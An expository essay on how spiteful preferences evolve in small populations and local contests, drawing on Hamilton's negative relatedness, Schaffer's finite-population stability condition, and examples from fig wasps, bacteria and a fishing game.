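# How spiteful preferences evolve in finite populations and contests

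## Payoffs, preferences and the two meanings of spite

In economics, a spiteful preference is a willingness to give up some of one's own material payoff to lower someone else's. Biologists instead use "spite" for acts that leave both the actor and the recipient with fewer offspring. Since at least 1970, when the biologist W. D. Hamilton addressed the question, theorists in both fields have asked whether evolution could make spite common. The question is most pressing when a few rivals compete for the same thing, as male wasps do for the females inside a single fig, or firms do in a market with few sellers.

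Selection acts on material success, such as surviving offspring or, for firms, profits and imitators. A preference for harming others reduces the material success of whoever has it, so we need to explain why selection would ever favour it.

### The expectation that selfishness wins

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market sorts firms by their results, whether those results came from reasoning or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller chose wisely.

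Three years later Milton Friedman used the same idea to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximize profits. He argued that a business that happens to behave like a profit maximizer prospers and expands, while others lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. Economists could therefore treat firms as if they maximized profits, whatever their managers were thinking. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the modern study of evolving preferences to these two arguments.

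Alchian's test for a firm's survival was "realized positive profits", which he expressly distinguished from maximum profits. The usual summary, that only profit maximizers survive, is therefore stronger than what he wrote. He thought survival depended on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, and pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. But a test of relative position also allows a runner to win by tripping the others.

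### Games, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The *material payoff* is what a player gains or loses, which may differ from what the player cares about. It determines how fast the player's strategy or preference spreads. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) treats it as a single measure, such as income or calories.

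Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses the example of two people who fish in the same lake. Each chooses an effort. If one fisher's effort is x and the neighbour's is y, the first fisher's material payoff is

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)·x − x².

The first term is the benefit from fishing. Each unit of effort brings in 10 minus half the neighbour's effort, because the neighbour's fishing thins the stock. The second term is the cost, which climbs faster and faster as effort rises. A selfish fisher who expects the neighbour's effort to be y does best where the derivative 10 − y/2 − 2x is zero, which gives the *best reply* x = 5 − y/4. The best reply is 5 to an idle neighbour and 3 to a neighbour whose effort is 8.

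A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the lake example, this happens when both fishers work at level 4, and each earns 16.

These fishers already harm each other. If both limited their effort to 3.33, each would earn 16.67, but then either could gain by fishing a little more. The harm is a by-product of self-interest and neither fisher wants it, so waste alone is not evidence of spite.

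In the lake game, the best reply falls as the neighbour's effort rises. Economists call such strategies *strategic substitutes*, and they are typical of competition over a shared resource. In other games the best reply rises with the other player's effort, and the strategies are *strategic complements*. Alger's general formula covers both cases by replacing the −1/2 that multiplies y with a number k between −1 and 1. With k = +1/2, the neighbour's effort makes one's own more productive, as in teamwork. The best reply becomes 5 + y/4, and the equilibrium effort rises to 6.67. Whether a rival responds to a more aggressive player by lowering or raising effort depends largely on which kind of game they are in.

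### Stable strategies in an infinite population

Selection can bring animals and plants to an equilibrium without any reasoning on their part. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, thought game theory was in one respect easier to apply to animals than to people. In human conflicts, it is hard to measure money and injury on a single scale of utility. In animal conflicts, each outcome can be measured by its contribution to reproductive success.

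Maynard Smith and George Price had introduced the central concept a year earlier. An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Suppose that a very small share of a population plays a mutant strategy y and the rest play the resident strategy x. Residents and mutants alike then meet residents almost all the time, so x is stable against y if

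w(x, x) > w(y, x).

For the resident strategy x to be stable, a resident must earn more against residents than a mutant playing y does. If the two earn the same, stability depends on the rare meetings with mutants, and x is stable only if it earns more against y than y earns against itself.

In the lake example, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is an effort of 4, the same as the Nash equilibrium. A newcomer whose genes fix its effort at 4.52 earns 15.73 against neighbours working at 4, while the residents still earn 16, so the newcomer's line dies out.

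The match between the ESS and selfish play holds generally under three assumptions that Alger and Weibull set out: the population is infinitely large, individuals meet at random, and each is programmed to play a given strategy. An ESS must then be a Nash equilibrium strategy of the game in material payoffs, which makes the mid-century expectation precise. An observer could not tell a population at an ESS from one of rational, purely selfish players.

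Even so, the population may not do well. Maynard Smith analysed a contest in which two animals display at each other until one gives up, and both lose more the longer it lasts. In the stable population, persistence times vary at random. Here too, no animal is spiteful, yet the average gain from a contest is exactly zero because, on average, the two contestants' combined losses equal the value of the prize.

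Of the three assumptions, infinite population size is the easiest to overlook. The newcomer with an effort of 4.52 lowers its own payoff, but it lowers its neighbour's more, from 16 to 14.97. In an infinite population this gives it no advantage, because the neighbour is one resident among infinitely many and the residents' average stays at 16. The size that matters here is N, the number of individuals among which selection acts. It is separate from n, the number who meet in a single game. Fishers may always meet in pairs (n = 2), whether the population has ten of them or ten million.

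### Letting preferences evolve

Programmed behaviour is a reasonable assumption for plants, but Güth and Peleg reject it for highly developed species, whose complex environments present too many different choices for genes to settle each one. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari had proposed letting selection act on preferences while individuals choose their own strategies. They illustrated this with a two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences and a disposition to reciprocate was stable. Güth and Kliemt (1998) named the method in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*. People in such a model do not choose with evolutionary success in mind, but their choices affect that success, which in turn affects which preferences survive.

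In a model of this kind, each individual inherits a preference, and those who meet play a Nash equilibrium of the game, with outcomes valued according to their own preferences. The preference whose bearers earn higher material payoffs then becomes more common, regardless of how satisfied they are. Alger and Weibull explain that the usual justification for assuming equilibrium play is that people adjust their behaviour much faster than preferences evolve.

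Most of this literature works with one simple family of preferences, in which a player maximizes

own material payoff + α × rival's material payoff.

The number α is the weight on the rival's payoff. It is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one. A fisher with α = −1/2 would give up as much as half a unit of payoff to cost the neighbour a whole unit. At α = −1, in a game for two, a player cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. That gap is the player's *relative payoff*, its own material payoff minus the average of its rivals'. (Wolfgang Leininger's papers on contests use the opposite sign, so a positive weight there means spite.)

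Alger puts a single fisher with α = −1/2 into the selfish population and assumes that people who meet can see each other's preferences. The spiteful fisher's best reply is 5 − x/8, where x is the neighbour's effort. It falls only half as steeply as a selfish fisher's, so the neighbour's effort discourages this fisher less. The neighbour knows this and cuts back to 3.87, while the spiteful fisher works at 4.52. The neighbour earns 14.98. The spiteful fisher earns 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that selfish fishers earn from one another, so spite invades the population.

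The programmed newcomer also worked at 4.52 but earned only 15.73. The difference arises entirely because the neighbour reduces its effort from 4 to 3.87 when it faces the spiteful fisher. When selection acts on strategies, a resident plays the same strategy against everyone, but when it acts on visible preferences, the resident can respond to its opponent's preferences. If the spiteful fisher could hide its preferences, the neighbour would stay at 4, and the spiteful fisher would choose 4.5 and earn 15.75, less than a selfish fisher earns.

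Spite has only a small advantage even when the preference is visible. Two spiteful fishers who meet each exert an effort of 4.44 and earn 14.81, less than the 14.98 that a selfish fisher earns against a spiteful one. Spite of this strength can enter a selfish population but cannot take it over completely.

### Two definitions of spite

So far, "spite" has had its economic meaning, a negative α, which concerns what drives behaviour. Alger and colleagues point out that in evolutionary biology the word refers to consequences, and biologists classify an act by how it affects the fitness of the actor and the recipient. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, gives the standard fourfold scheme, based on lifetime reproductive success. Behaviour is mutually beneficial if both parties gain, selfish if the actor gains at the recipient's expense, altruistic if the actor loses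 and the recipient gains, and spiteful if both lose.

The fisher with α = −1/2 is spiteful by the economic definition. If payoff stands for lifetime fitness, the same fisher is selfish by the biological definition, because it gets 16.02 and a fisher with selfish preferences would have got 16. Conversely, a bacterium has no preferences, but it is spiteful by the biological definition if its behaviour lowers both its own fitness and its neighbour's.

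Biologists have long debated whether animals that hold "super-territories", larger than they need, are spiteful. Several papers from the late 1970s proposed that animals might do this to shut others out. Taking the extra land reduces the number of offspring that both the holder and its neighbours produce, which looks like spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, returned to the original model and counted the offspring that survive to adulthood instead of the offspring produced. With fewer young animals about, the holder's own young face less competition for a territory in the next generation. Selection enlarges territories only as long as this benefit outweighs the holder's loss of offspring from keeping the extra land, so Patel and colleagues class the behaviour as selfish.

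A human landowner who did the same thing could well be spiteful in the economic sense, because the economic definition depends on the motive and not, like the biological one, on the final count of descendants. Someone who gives up income to hold idle land purely so that the neighbours go without is acting on a negative α, even if their children later profit from the neighbours' decline. If the landowner did it for that later profit, the motive would be ordinary self-interest.

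Not all biologists accept that final count as the test. D. B. Krupp argued in 2013 for classifying harmful traits by their primary effects alone, which would make the super-territory spiteful. Patel and colleagues object that this blurs a real difference in how the two kinds of harm evolve. Harm that eventually gives the actor a net benefit can spread even if it falls on others indiscriminately, but without that benefit, they argue, harm can spread only if the actor aims it at individuals less closely related to it than others are. Some authors keep both senses and distinguish them with an adjective. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) uses "strong" spite for behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and "weak" spite for behaviour that raises it.

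The choice of definition affects how rare spite appears to be. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) describes acts that harm both parties as rare in animals and surprisingly common in humans. Few animal cases are known partly because it is difficult to show that a harmful act will never benefit its actor later. A laboratory subject who pays to reduce a stranger's earnings has shown a negative α, if nothing else explains the choice, but this is little evidence about the subject's lifetime fitness.

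### Two ways for spite to pay

Alger and Weibull conclude from the literature that selection favours pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Economic spite can evolve when others can observe preferences or when the population is small.

In a small population, a player improves its own standing by lowering a rival's payoff, and this gain can outweigh the payoff it gives up to do so. If only the programmed fisher working at 4.52 and its neighbour at 4 were compared, the programmed fisher's higher payoff (15.73 against 14.97) would cause overfishing to spread.

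When preferences are visible, a player known to be spiteful can gain from how others adjust, as the fisher with α = −1/2 did when the neighbour cut back. Under strategic complements, rivals respond to aggression with more aggression, so a player gains by being known as altruistic instead.

Each mechanism can work without the other. Harming rivals in a small population is advantageous even among programmed players who know nothing about each other, and visible spite is advantageous even in an infinite population.

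## Hamilton's argument: harm pays when rivals are few or local

In the lake example, a fisher who overfishes loses a little and makes the neighbour lose more. Whether overfishing then spreads depends on how many fishers there are. W. D. Hamilton's papers of 1970 and 1971 contain the reasoning needed to work out the number. He had earlier thought that selection could not favour spite, but changed his mind when he found a better way to measure how closely two animals are related.

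### Why everyone else is negatively related

Hamilton's theory of 1964 was mainly about altruism. A gene that makes an animal help others can spread, even at a cost to the helper, if the animals it helps tend to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as

R × B > C,

where C is the number of offspring the act costs the actor, B is the number it adds for the recipient, and R is their relatedness. Full siblings usually have R = 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays if a sibling gains more than two. For a harmful act B is negative, and the left-hand side can exceed a positive cost only if R is negative too.

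Negative values of R seemed impossible for a long time. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains that biologists commonly read R as the probability that two animals have inherited the same copy of a gene, and a probability can't be below zero. According to Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, Hamilton came to accept negative values after discussions with George Price. Price had found a general equation for changes in gene frequency. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, describes how Hamilton used this equation to show that R is a regression coefficient, which compares the recipient with the population average. R is positive if the recipient carries the actor's genes more often than the average member of the population does, and negative if it carries them less often. Harming a recipient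 with negative R makes the actor's genes more common.

The actor itself belongs to the population and pulls the average towards its own genes, so everyone else falls slightly below that average. Suppose there are N individuals and the actor has no particular kin among them. It is related to itself by 1 and to each of the others by R, and its relatedness to the population as a whole is zero by definition. Therefore

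(1/N) × 1 + ((N − 1)/N) × R = 0,

1 + (N − 1) × R = 0,

R = −1/(N − 1).

Gardner gives this derivation and credits the result to Hamilton's later work and to Alan Grafen. Relatedness is −1 in a population of two, −1/4 in a population of five and only −1/100 in a population of 101.

Now suppose an act costs the actor c and does harm h. Putting B = −h into Hamilton's rule gives h/(N − 1) > c, so the act spreads when

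h > (N − 1) × c.

The *rival weight*, ρ = 1/(N − 1), is how much a unit of harm to a rival is worth to the actor, in units of the actor's own payoff.

The same condition follows from counting, without any genetics. Suppose five animals produce 20 young each in a place where only five of the hundred can survive to breed. One animal gives up one of its own young to destroy some of a rival's. If it destroys six, 93 young remain and 19 of them are its own, which is 20.4% instead of 20%. If it destroys only three, its share falls to 19 out of 96, or 19.8%. If it destroys four, it breaks even, with 19 out of 95. When N = 5 and the animal gives up one young, the harm must exceed 4 because the loss is averaged over four rivals. It doesn't matter whether one rival bears the whole loss or several share it.

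In the lake, the programmed fisher gave up 0.27 to reduce the neighbour's earnings by 1.03, just under four times as much. If four fishers meet in two pairs, the overworking fisher earns 15.73 while its three rivals average 15.66, so overfishing spreads. With six fishers, the rivals average 15.79, so overfishing dies out. Mark Schaffer later used this comparison to define stability in finite populations.

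Bystanders benefit more from an act of aggression than the actor does. When the actor destroys six of a rival's young, each of the three bystanders ends up with 20 of the 93 that remain, a larger share than the actor's, and has given up nothing. Patel and colleagues compare the relief from competition to a public good, an idea they trace to the economist Gordon Tullock. In a population of N, the actor receives about 1/N of that relief, so it has less reason to harm rivals as the population grows.

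Hamilton did not expect this effect to matter much, because a population small enough to make harm worthwhile is likely to go extinct anyway. Gardner quotes him describing spite as "the final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

### Small groups inside large populations

Animals rarely compete equally with every member of their species. A wingless male wasp, for example, competes for mates only with the other males in its fig, however many figs there are in the forest. Gardner argues that Hamilton was right about tiny populations, but that the relevant population is the set of competitors. He made this argument in a thesis chapter that he and Stuart West also published as *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004).

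They describe the situation with a number a, the *scale of competition*. It is the fraction of competition for places in the next generation that takes place inside the local group. At a = 1, groupmates compete only with each other, and at a = 0 they compete only with the population at large. An individual's fitness is its payoff divided by the average payoff of its competitors, which is

a × (group average) + (1 − a) × (population average).

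Suppose a group has n unrelated members and belongs to a very large population. One member spends c to cost a groupmate h. The group's total payoff falls by c + h, so its average falls by (c + h)/n. The population average hardly moves, because the group is such a small part of it. The average of the actor's competitors therefore falls by a(c + h)/n. The actor comes out ahead if this is more than its own loss, c, which means

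h > ((n − a)/a) × c.

Each unit of a groupmate's payoff thus has a weight of −a/(n − a) for the actor, so selection favors harm when it is more than (n − a)/a times the actor's own loss. Since (n − a)/a equals n/a − 1, this is Hamilton's condition with N replaced by n/a. A group of five with half its competition inside the group has the same condition as a population of ten, and the harm must be more than nine times the actor's loss.

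As a check, if everyone starts with a payoff of 100 and the actor gives up 1 to reduce a groupmate's payoff by 9, the actor is left with 99. The group average drops to 98 while the population average stays at 100. With half of the competition inside the group (a = 0.5), the competitors' average is also 99, so any more harm puts the actor ahead. If all competition were inside the group, the harm would only have to exceed 4. If only a tenth were, it would have to exceed 49, the same threshold as in a single population of 50.

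Gardner's own formula is more general because it allows some groupmates to be clones of the actor. If the actor and its clones make up a share k of the group, and the actor harms only the rest, its relatedness to its victims is −ak/(1 − ak). An actor with no clones in the group has k = 1/n, which gives −a/(n − a) again.

These results assume that payoffs matter only in proportion to what competitors get. That is reasonable where the number of places is fixed, but wrong where a less productive group leaves places empty. Gardner also assumes that mutants differ only slightly from residents and that costs and harms are additive. For a real species, he recommends writing down how fitness depends on behaviour and deriving the condition from that.

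Local competition, which favors spite, works against altruism. An altruist does worse than its groupmates but raises the group's output, which helps its genes only if the extra young can compete outside the group. A spiteful individual lowers the group's output but may do better than its groupmates. The more local the competition, the more success depends on outdoing groupmates, and the better spite does against altruism.

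### How large a territory should grow

In 1979, Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker applied this reasoning to super-territories. In their model, extra land benefits the holder only by keeping others from breeding on it. Holding land takes effort, so a holder loses a fraction s of its potential offspring for each unit of territory. (Patel and colleagues write this loss as a, which is unrelated to the scale of competition.) A holder of z units therefore produces a fraction 1 − sz of its potential offspring.

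Hamilton's condition gives the stable size. Suppose everyone takes z units and one animal takes a unit more. This costs the animal s. The extra unit would have made up 1/z of someone else's territory, so the others lose (1 − sz)/z offspring between them. Taking the land pays as long as

(1 − sz)/z > (N − 1) × s,

which simplifies to z < 1/(sN). Territories grow until they reach 1/(sN) units and then stop.

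If each unit takes away 5% of potential offspring, the stable territory is 2 units in a population of 10 and 0.2 units in a population of 100. Because sz equals 1/N at the stable size, a holder always gives up 1/N of the offspring it could have had, which is a tenth in the small population and a hundredth in the large one. Super-territories are therefore plausible only where very few animals compete.

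Patel and colleagues found the same stable territory size when they divided the population into local groups and let only some of the young leave home. Limited dispersal intensifies local competition, which favours larger territories, but it also makes neighbours relatives, so harming them is less worthwhile. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. The n/a rule does not apply here because it assumes that groupmates are unrelated.

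### Is this harm selfish or spiteful?

Patel and colleagues reject the label "spiteful" for such harm, though Hamilton's negative relatedness made it a natural choice. In the example of five animals with 20 young each, every animal can expect one surviving offspring before anyone does harm. If one animal gives up one of its young to destroy six of a rival's, the expected numbers become 1.02 for the actor, 0.75 for the victim and 1.08 for each bystander. The actor can expect more surviving offspring than if it had done nothing, so its behaviour is selfish by the biological definition.

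Patel and colleagues argue that the relatedness of −1/(N − 1) counts the actor's own share of the reduced competition as a benefit to its kin, because it comes from comparing the victim with the whole population, including the actor. They compare the victim with the bystanders instead. An actor that picks victims at random is as similar to them as to the bystanders, so its relatedness to the victims is zero and selection can favor the harm only if the actor benefits directly.

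True spite then requires *kin discrimination*, the ability to aim harm at less related individuals. Suppose the three bystanders are clones of the actor and the victim is not. The actor again gives up one of its young but destroys only three of the victim's. Its expected number of survivors falls to 0.99, while each clone's rises to 1.04. The four clones' combined total rises from 4 to 4.11, so their genes spread even though the actor has lost. With k = 4/5 and all competition local, Gardner's formula gives a relatedness of −4, so selection would favor any harm greater than a quarter of its cost to the actor.

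Krupp, in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, counts only primary effects, here the actor's loss of one and the victim's loss of six, so the random attack would still be spiteful. The relief from competition comes afterwards and is spread thinly over the whole neighbourhood, so Krupp thinks it is weak evidence of what the behaviour is adapted to do. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for instance, releases molecules that gather iron for its neighbours and also toxins that kill them. In a population of constant size, both behaviours raise the fitness of some individuals and lower that of others. Krupp argues that only the primary effects distinguish the help from the attack.

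The constant-size point comes from Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*. If the number of places is fixed, gains and losses in fitness must sum to zero, so an act that is spiteful towards some individuals is necessarily altruistic towards others. They use this to argue against an older distinction between "Hamiltonian" spite, which spreads because it harms non-relatives, and "Wilsonian" spite, named after E. O. Wilson, which spreads because it benefits relatives. The clones in the example fit both descriptions. Lehmann and colleagues also modelled harm to immigrants in small local groups and found that selection favours it when groups are small and migration is low. Group size and migration rate also determine whether the harm counts as selfish or spiteful.

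The choice of label doesn't affect which behaviour spreads. Krupp's version of the rule adds up the primary effects and subtracts the change in competition, so a random attack succeeds when −c + (c + h)/N is positive. Patel and colleagues ask whether the actor ends up with more surviving offspring. Both conditions simplify to h > (N − 1)c. Some biologists have used both labels. West, for example, co-wrote the published version of Gardner's 2004 chapter, which rejects Robert Boyd's argument that reduced competition makes such harm selfish, and also co-wrote the 2020 paper that calls indiscriminate harm selfish.

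The distinction is useful to field biologists because it predicts that an actor has to spare its relatives only when the harm leaves the actor worse off.

### Fighting in fig wasps and other insects

Most behaviour that biologists have called spiteful probably benefits the animal that does it. Foster and colleagues list thirteen cases, including gulls that kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them and vervet monkeys that destroy a competitor's food source, and find a likely advantage to the actor in each. Hamilton had explained some examples this way. Before pupating, larvae of the mosquito *Toxorhynchites* kill other larvae nearby and leave them uneaten. Hamilton pointed out that a pupa is helpless and that the other larvae might otherwise have eaten it.

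Fig wasps are a better test because their competition is so local. In many species the males have no wings. They hatch, fight, mate and die inside one fig, while the females fly off to lay eggs elsewhere, so for the males a is close to 1. Some males have jaws that can cut off a rival's head. Patel and colleagues cite these wasps as a possible case of extreme selfishness and state that fighting becomes much more intense as the number of males in a fig declines.

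The comparison between species supports part of this. *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* recounts that males fought less in species with a higher density of females, but that relatedness did not reduce fighting, contrary to what Hamilton had once expected. Across the 25 species studied, the share of males with the most severe injuries ranged from under 1% to 48%. After correction for shared ancestry, the number of females in a fig accounted for 28% of the variation in injury levels, while relatedness accounted for 6%, which was not statistically significant.

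Relatedness had no effect, as the theory of local competition predicts. If all the males in a fig are brothers, a brother is no more closely related than the average competitor, and sparing him only makes another brother lose out. The effect of female numbers also makes sense, since each mating is worth more when few are available, but it is not direct evidence that males do more harm when they have fewer rivals.

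Murray (1987), in *The closed environment of the fig receptacle*, measured fights and injuries within one species, *Philotrypesis pilosa*, and found that conflict did the most harm overall at an intermediate density of males. The harm also rose with the density of females, the reverse of the pattern between species. He found no evidence that males were less aggressive towards relatives.

In the Australian species *Sycoscapter australis*, about a quarter of the males suffered fatal injuries, according to *Male mating tactics and lethal combat* (2001). Injuries increased with the number of males per available female, but this ratio explained little of the variation. Seventeen percent of the males left the fig where they hatched, so competition was less local than biologists usually assume.

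Males of other wasps fight more when crowded. *Melittobia australica* males kill most of their competitors, and the review *Beyond sex allocation* reports that their fights become more intense as density rises and are no milder between relatives. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* describes experiments that put 4 or 10 males of varying relatedness in an arena. Again, crowding increased the fighting and relatedness made no difference.

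These results do not necessarily contradict Hamilton's condition, which is about how much harm justifies a given loss to the actor. Ten males in a box meet more often than four, so they can fight more in total even if each fight is worth less to them. A proper test would measure the risk a male takes per encounter, rather than total injuries, as the number of competitors changes and the number of females stays constant.

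The evidence from fig wasps shows fairly consistently that males do not spare their kin, which fits the selfish account. Gardner had raised the possibility of spite in 2004, based on a model by Klaus Reinhold in which males that could recognize kin would fight non-relatives even when this lowered their own fitness overall. He noted that nobody had tested whether fig wasps can recognize kin. Cook, Reuter and colleagues later found, in *Fighting in fig wasps*, that few figs contained brothers and that every fight they observed was between unrelated males. About 20% of the fights were between males of different species. Because brothers were so rare, males could fight everyone they met and almost never harm one, so the absence of fights between brothers is no evidence that males discriminate.

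These fights are not automatically spiteful under Krupp's classification either. A male that kills a rival and mates with the female they were fighting over benefits directly, and both sides would call that selfish.

### Killers with nothing to lose

The clearest cases of true spite involve animals that cannot reproduce, because reduced competition cannot bring them any offspring. Certain parasitic wasps lay one male and one female egg in a host insect, and each egg divides into a brood of genetically identical larvae. As Gardner describes, some of these larvae develop early, never become adults, and kill siblings of the opposite sex, which leaves more of the host for the killer's own clone. Most of the killers are female. A female larva shares all her genes with her sisters, but her relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4. *Spiteful soldiers and sex ratio conflict* (2006) treats these "soldiers"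 as spiteful. They meet Patel and colleagues' requirement because they aim the harm at less related individuals and can gain nothing for themselves.

Similarly, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, which makes room for the queen's sons. Foster and colleagues put a worker's relatedness at 0.15 to other workers' sons and 0.25 to the queen's. The difference is modest, but workers have little reproduction of their own to lose. A worker is negatively related to the nephew she eats when relatedness is measured against the average male egg in the colony.

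Red fire ants discriminate more finely, by a single gene. Workers that carry one variant of it kill queens that lack the variant. Because victims never carry the variant, their relatedness to the killer at that gene is −p/(1 − p), where p is how common the variant is. In Foster and colleagues' simplified model, this is −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries the variant and −4 when four-fifths do. The formula is the same as Gardner's for clones under fully local competition, with carriers of the variant in place of the clone. If such killing lowers the killer's fitness, it is hard to get started in a large population, because relatedness to victims is only slightly negative when the variant is rare. Gardner points out that the variant need only be common among the few queens competing in one colony, which can happen by chance.

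Bacteria provide the best evidence on the scale of competition, because researchers can change how locally they compete. Many bacteria make *bacteriocins*, toxins that kill other strains of the same species but not the producer's own clone, which is immune. *Escherichia coli* cells may have to burst to release theirs, and a cell that dies this way has no later offspring to benefit from reduced competition. Krupp would call that spite, as would Patel and colleagues.

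Suppose the producer's clone makes up half the local group. If all competition is local, Gardner's formula gives the producer a relatedness of −1 to its victims, so selection favors the toxin when it reduces the victims' fitness by more than it reduces the producer's. If half the competition is local, relatedness is −1/3 and the victims' loss must be more than three times the producer's. If none of it is local, relatedness is zero and selection doesn't favor the toxin, however much harm it does.

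Spite also depends on the size of the clone. When the clone is a tiny part of the group, the benefits of killing go mostly to unrelated individuals, and when it fills the group, there are no unrelated rivals to kill. Gardner therefore expects the most spite at intermediate levels of kinship. The spider mite study found this pattern in fighting between males.

In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested both predictions in the laboratory. The spiteful strains did better when competition was local rather than global, and when relatedness was intermediate rather than high. This directly supports the role of a, but only for harm that spares the actor's clone. The insect studies, which bear on indiscriminate harm, did not vary the scale of competition in this way.

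## Schaffer's definition of stability in a finite population

Hamilton's condition determines whether selection favors a particular act of harm, but not how much harm will evolve. A fisher who works at 4.52 can invade a population of four who work at 4, yet the population need not settle at 4.52. Finding the effort at which it settles requires a definition of stability that works when N is small. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) defines a strategy as stable if a single mutant never earns more than the residents do on average, counting the mutant's effect on them.

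### A mutant never meets itself

The standard definition of an ESS assumes that mutants and residents face the same mix of opponents, which isn't true in a finite population. In a population of ten with one mutant, the mutant can meet only residents, while each resident can meet the mutant or any of the eight other residents. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, argues that the standard definition fails because of this difference.

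In the hawk–dove game, for example, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. When two hawks meet they fight, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 4, so each gets −1 on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, which retreats and gets 0. Two doves get 1 each on average. In an infinite population, the ESS is to play hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against residents who do this, so stability depends on the rare meetings with mutants. A mutant that always plays hawk gets −1 against another such mutant, while a resident gets −0.5, so the mutant dies out.

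In a population of ten, a lone hawk meets only residents, so it earns 0.5. Residents also earn 0.5 against each other, but they get −0.5 against the hawk, so their average falls to 0.39, below the hawk's. The hawk would still earn more than the residents in a population of a million, though by very little.

According to Neill, Riley (1979) and Vickery (1987) showed that a mutant can invade a finite population that is at a standard ESS. In a 1988 reply to Vickery, Maynard Smith argued that a finite hawk–dove population is more likely to end up with everyone playing the same mixed strategy than with a mixture of pure hawks and pure doves, according to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004). Schaffer instead changed the definition of an ESS.

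### The condition for any population and contest size

Suppose n individuals, chosen at random from a population of N, meet in each contest. One mutant in the population plays y, and everyone else, the residents, plays x. Let w(y, x) be the mutant's payoff against residents, w(x, x) a resident's payoff when all its rivals are residents, and w(x, y) a resident's payoff when the mutant is among its rivals.

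The mutant always meets residents, so it expects w(y, x). A resident has n − 1 rivals in a contest. They come from the N − 1 other individuals, one of which is the mutant, so the resident meets the mutant with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). Its expected payoff is

(1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1)) × w(x, x) + (n − 1)/(N − 1) × w(x, y).

For x to be stable, no y may earn the mutant more than this. The first term doesn't depend on y, so we can drop it when looking for the mutant's best choice. The strategy x is stable if y = x maximizes

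w(y, x) − (n − 1)/(N − 1) × w(x, y).

Leininger (2008) derives the condition this way in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, gets the same condition by averaging over everyone except the mutant. He divides these others into n − 1 "internal" players, who are in the mutant's game, and N − n "external" players, whom the mutant cannot affect. The weight (n − 1)/(N − 1) is the internal players' share of the N − 1 others.

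If the whole population meets in one contest (n = N), the weight is 1 and the stable strategy maximizes relative payoff. If N grows while n stays fixed, the weight shrinks towards zero and behaviour approaches Nash equilibrium.

In two-player games the weight is 1/(N − 1), Hamilton's figure. When more players meet, harm to any one rival still counts for 1/(N − 1), and the weight looks larger only because the mutant affects more rivals at once. An act that hurts a single rival therefore loses its value as N grows, but an act that hurts every rival, such as flooding a shared market, does not, provided that each rival's loss stays the same size.

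For the lake, where fishers meet in pairs, the mutant's best effort maximizes

(10 − x/2)·y − y² − ρ × [(10 − y/2)·x − x²],

with ρ = 1/(N − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero, and then putting y = x, gives a stable effort of 20/(5 − ρ). In the teamwork version of the game, where a neighbour's effort helps instead of hurting, it is 20/(3 + ρ).

| Population | Weight on the rival's payoff | Effort in the lake | Payoff in the lake | Effort in teamwork |
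|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 12.50 | 5 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 4.29 | 15.31 | 6 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 4.09 | 15.81 | 6.43 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 4.01 | 15.98 | 6.64 |
| Infinite | 0 | 4 | 16 | 6.67 |

Four fishers therefore settle at an effort of 4.29. A small population leads to too much effort in the lake game and too little in the teamwork game, because individuals hurt their teammates by slacking. With only two individuals, the stable effort is 5 in both games, because the term that links the players' efforts is the same in both payoffs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

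The hawk–dove population also becomes more aggressive as it gets smaller. With the payoffs above, the stable probability of playing hawk is N/(2(N − 2)), which is 0.51 in a population of 100, 0.625 in a population of ten, and 1 in a population of four, where nobody plays dove.

### Relative payoff without a motive

Schaffer rightly put "spiteful" in quotation marks, since his condition describes what individuals do in a stable population and would hold even for plants. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) notes that the players in such a model merely represent behaviours, so it makes no difference what they know. Players in a stable population behave as if each rationally maximized its own payoff minus the weighted payoff of its rivals. This equivalence is useful for calculation, but it is not evidence that anyone wants rivals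 to do badly.

In the lake example with a population of four, fishers whose genes fix their effort at 4.29 exert the same effort at the stable point as rational fishers with α = −1/3, so observing the population there can't reveal which kind it contains. If one neighbour stopped fishing, a rational fisher with that preference would raise its effort to 5, while a programmed fisher would stay at 4.29. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to change what the rivals do and see who responds.

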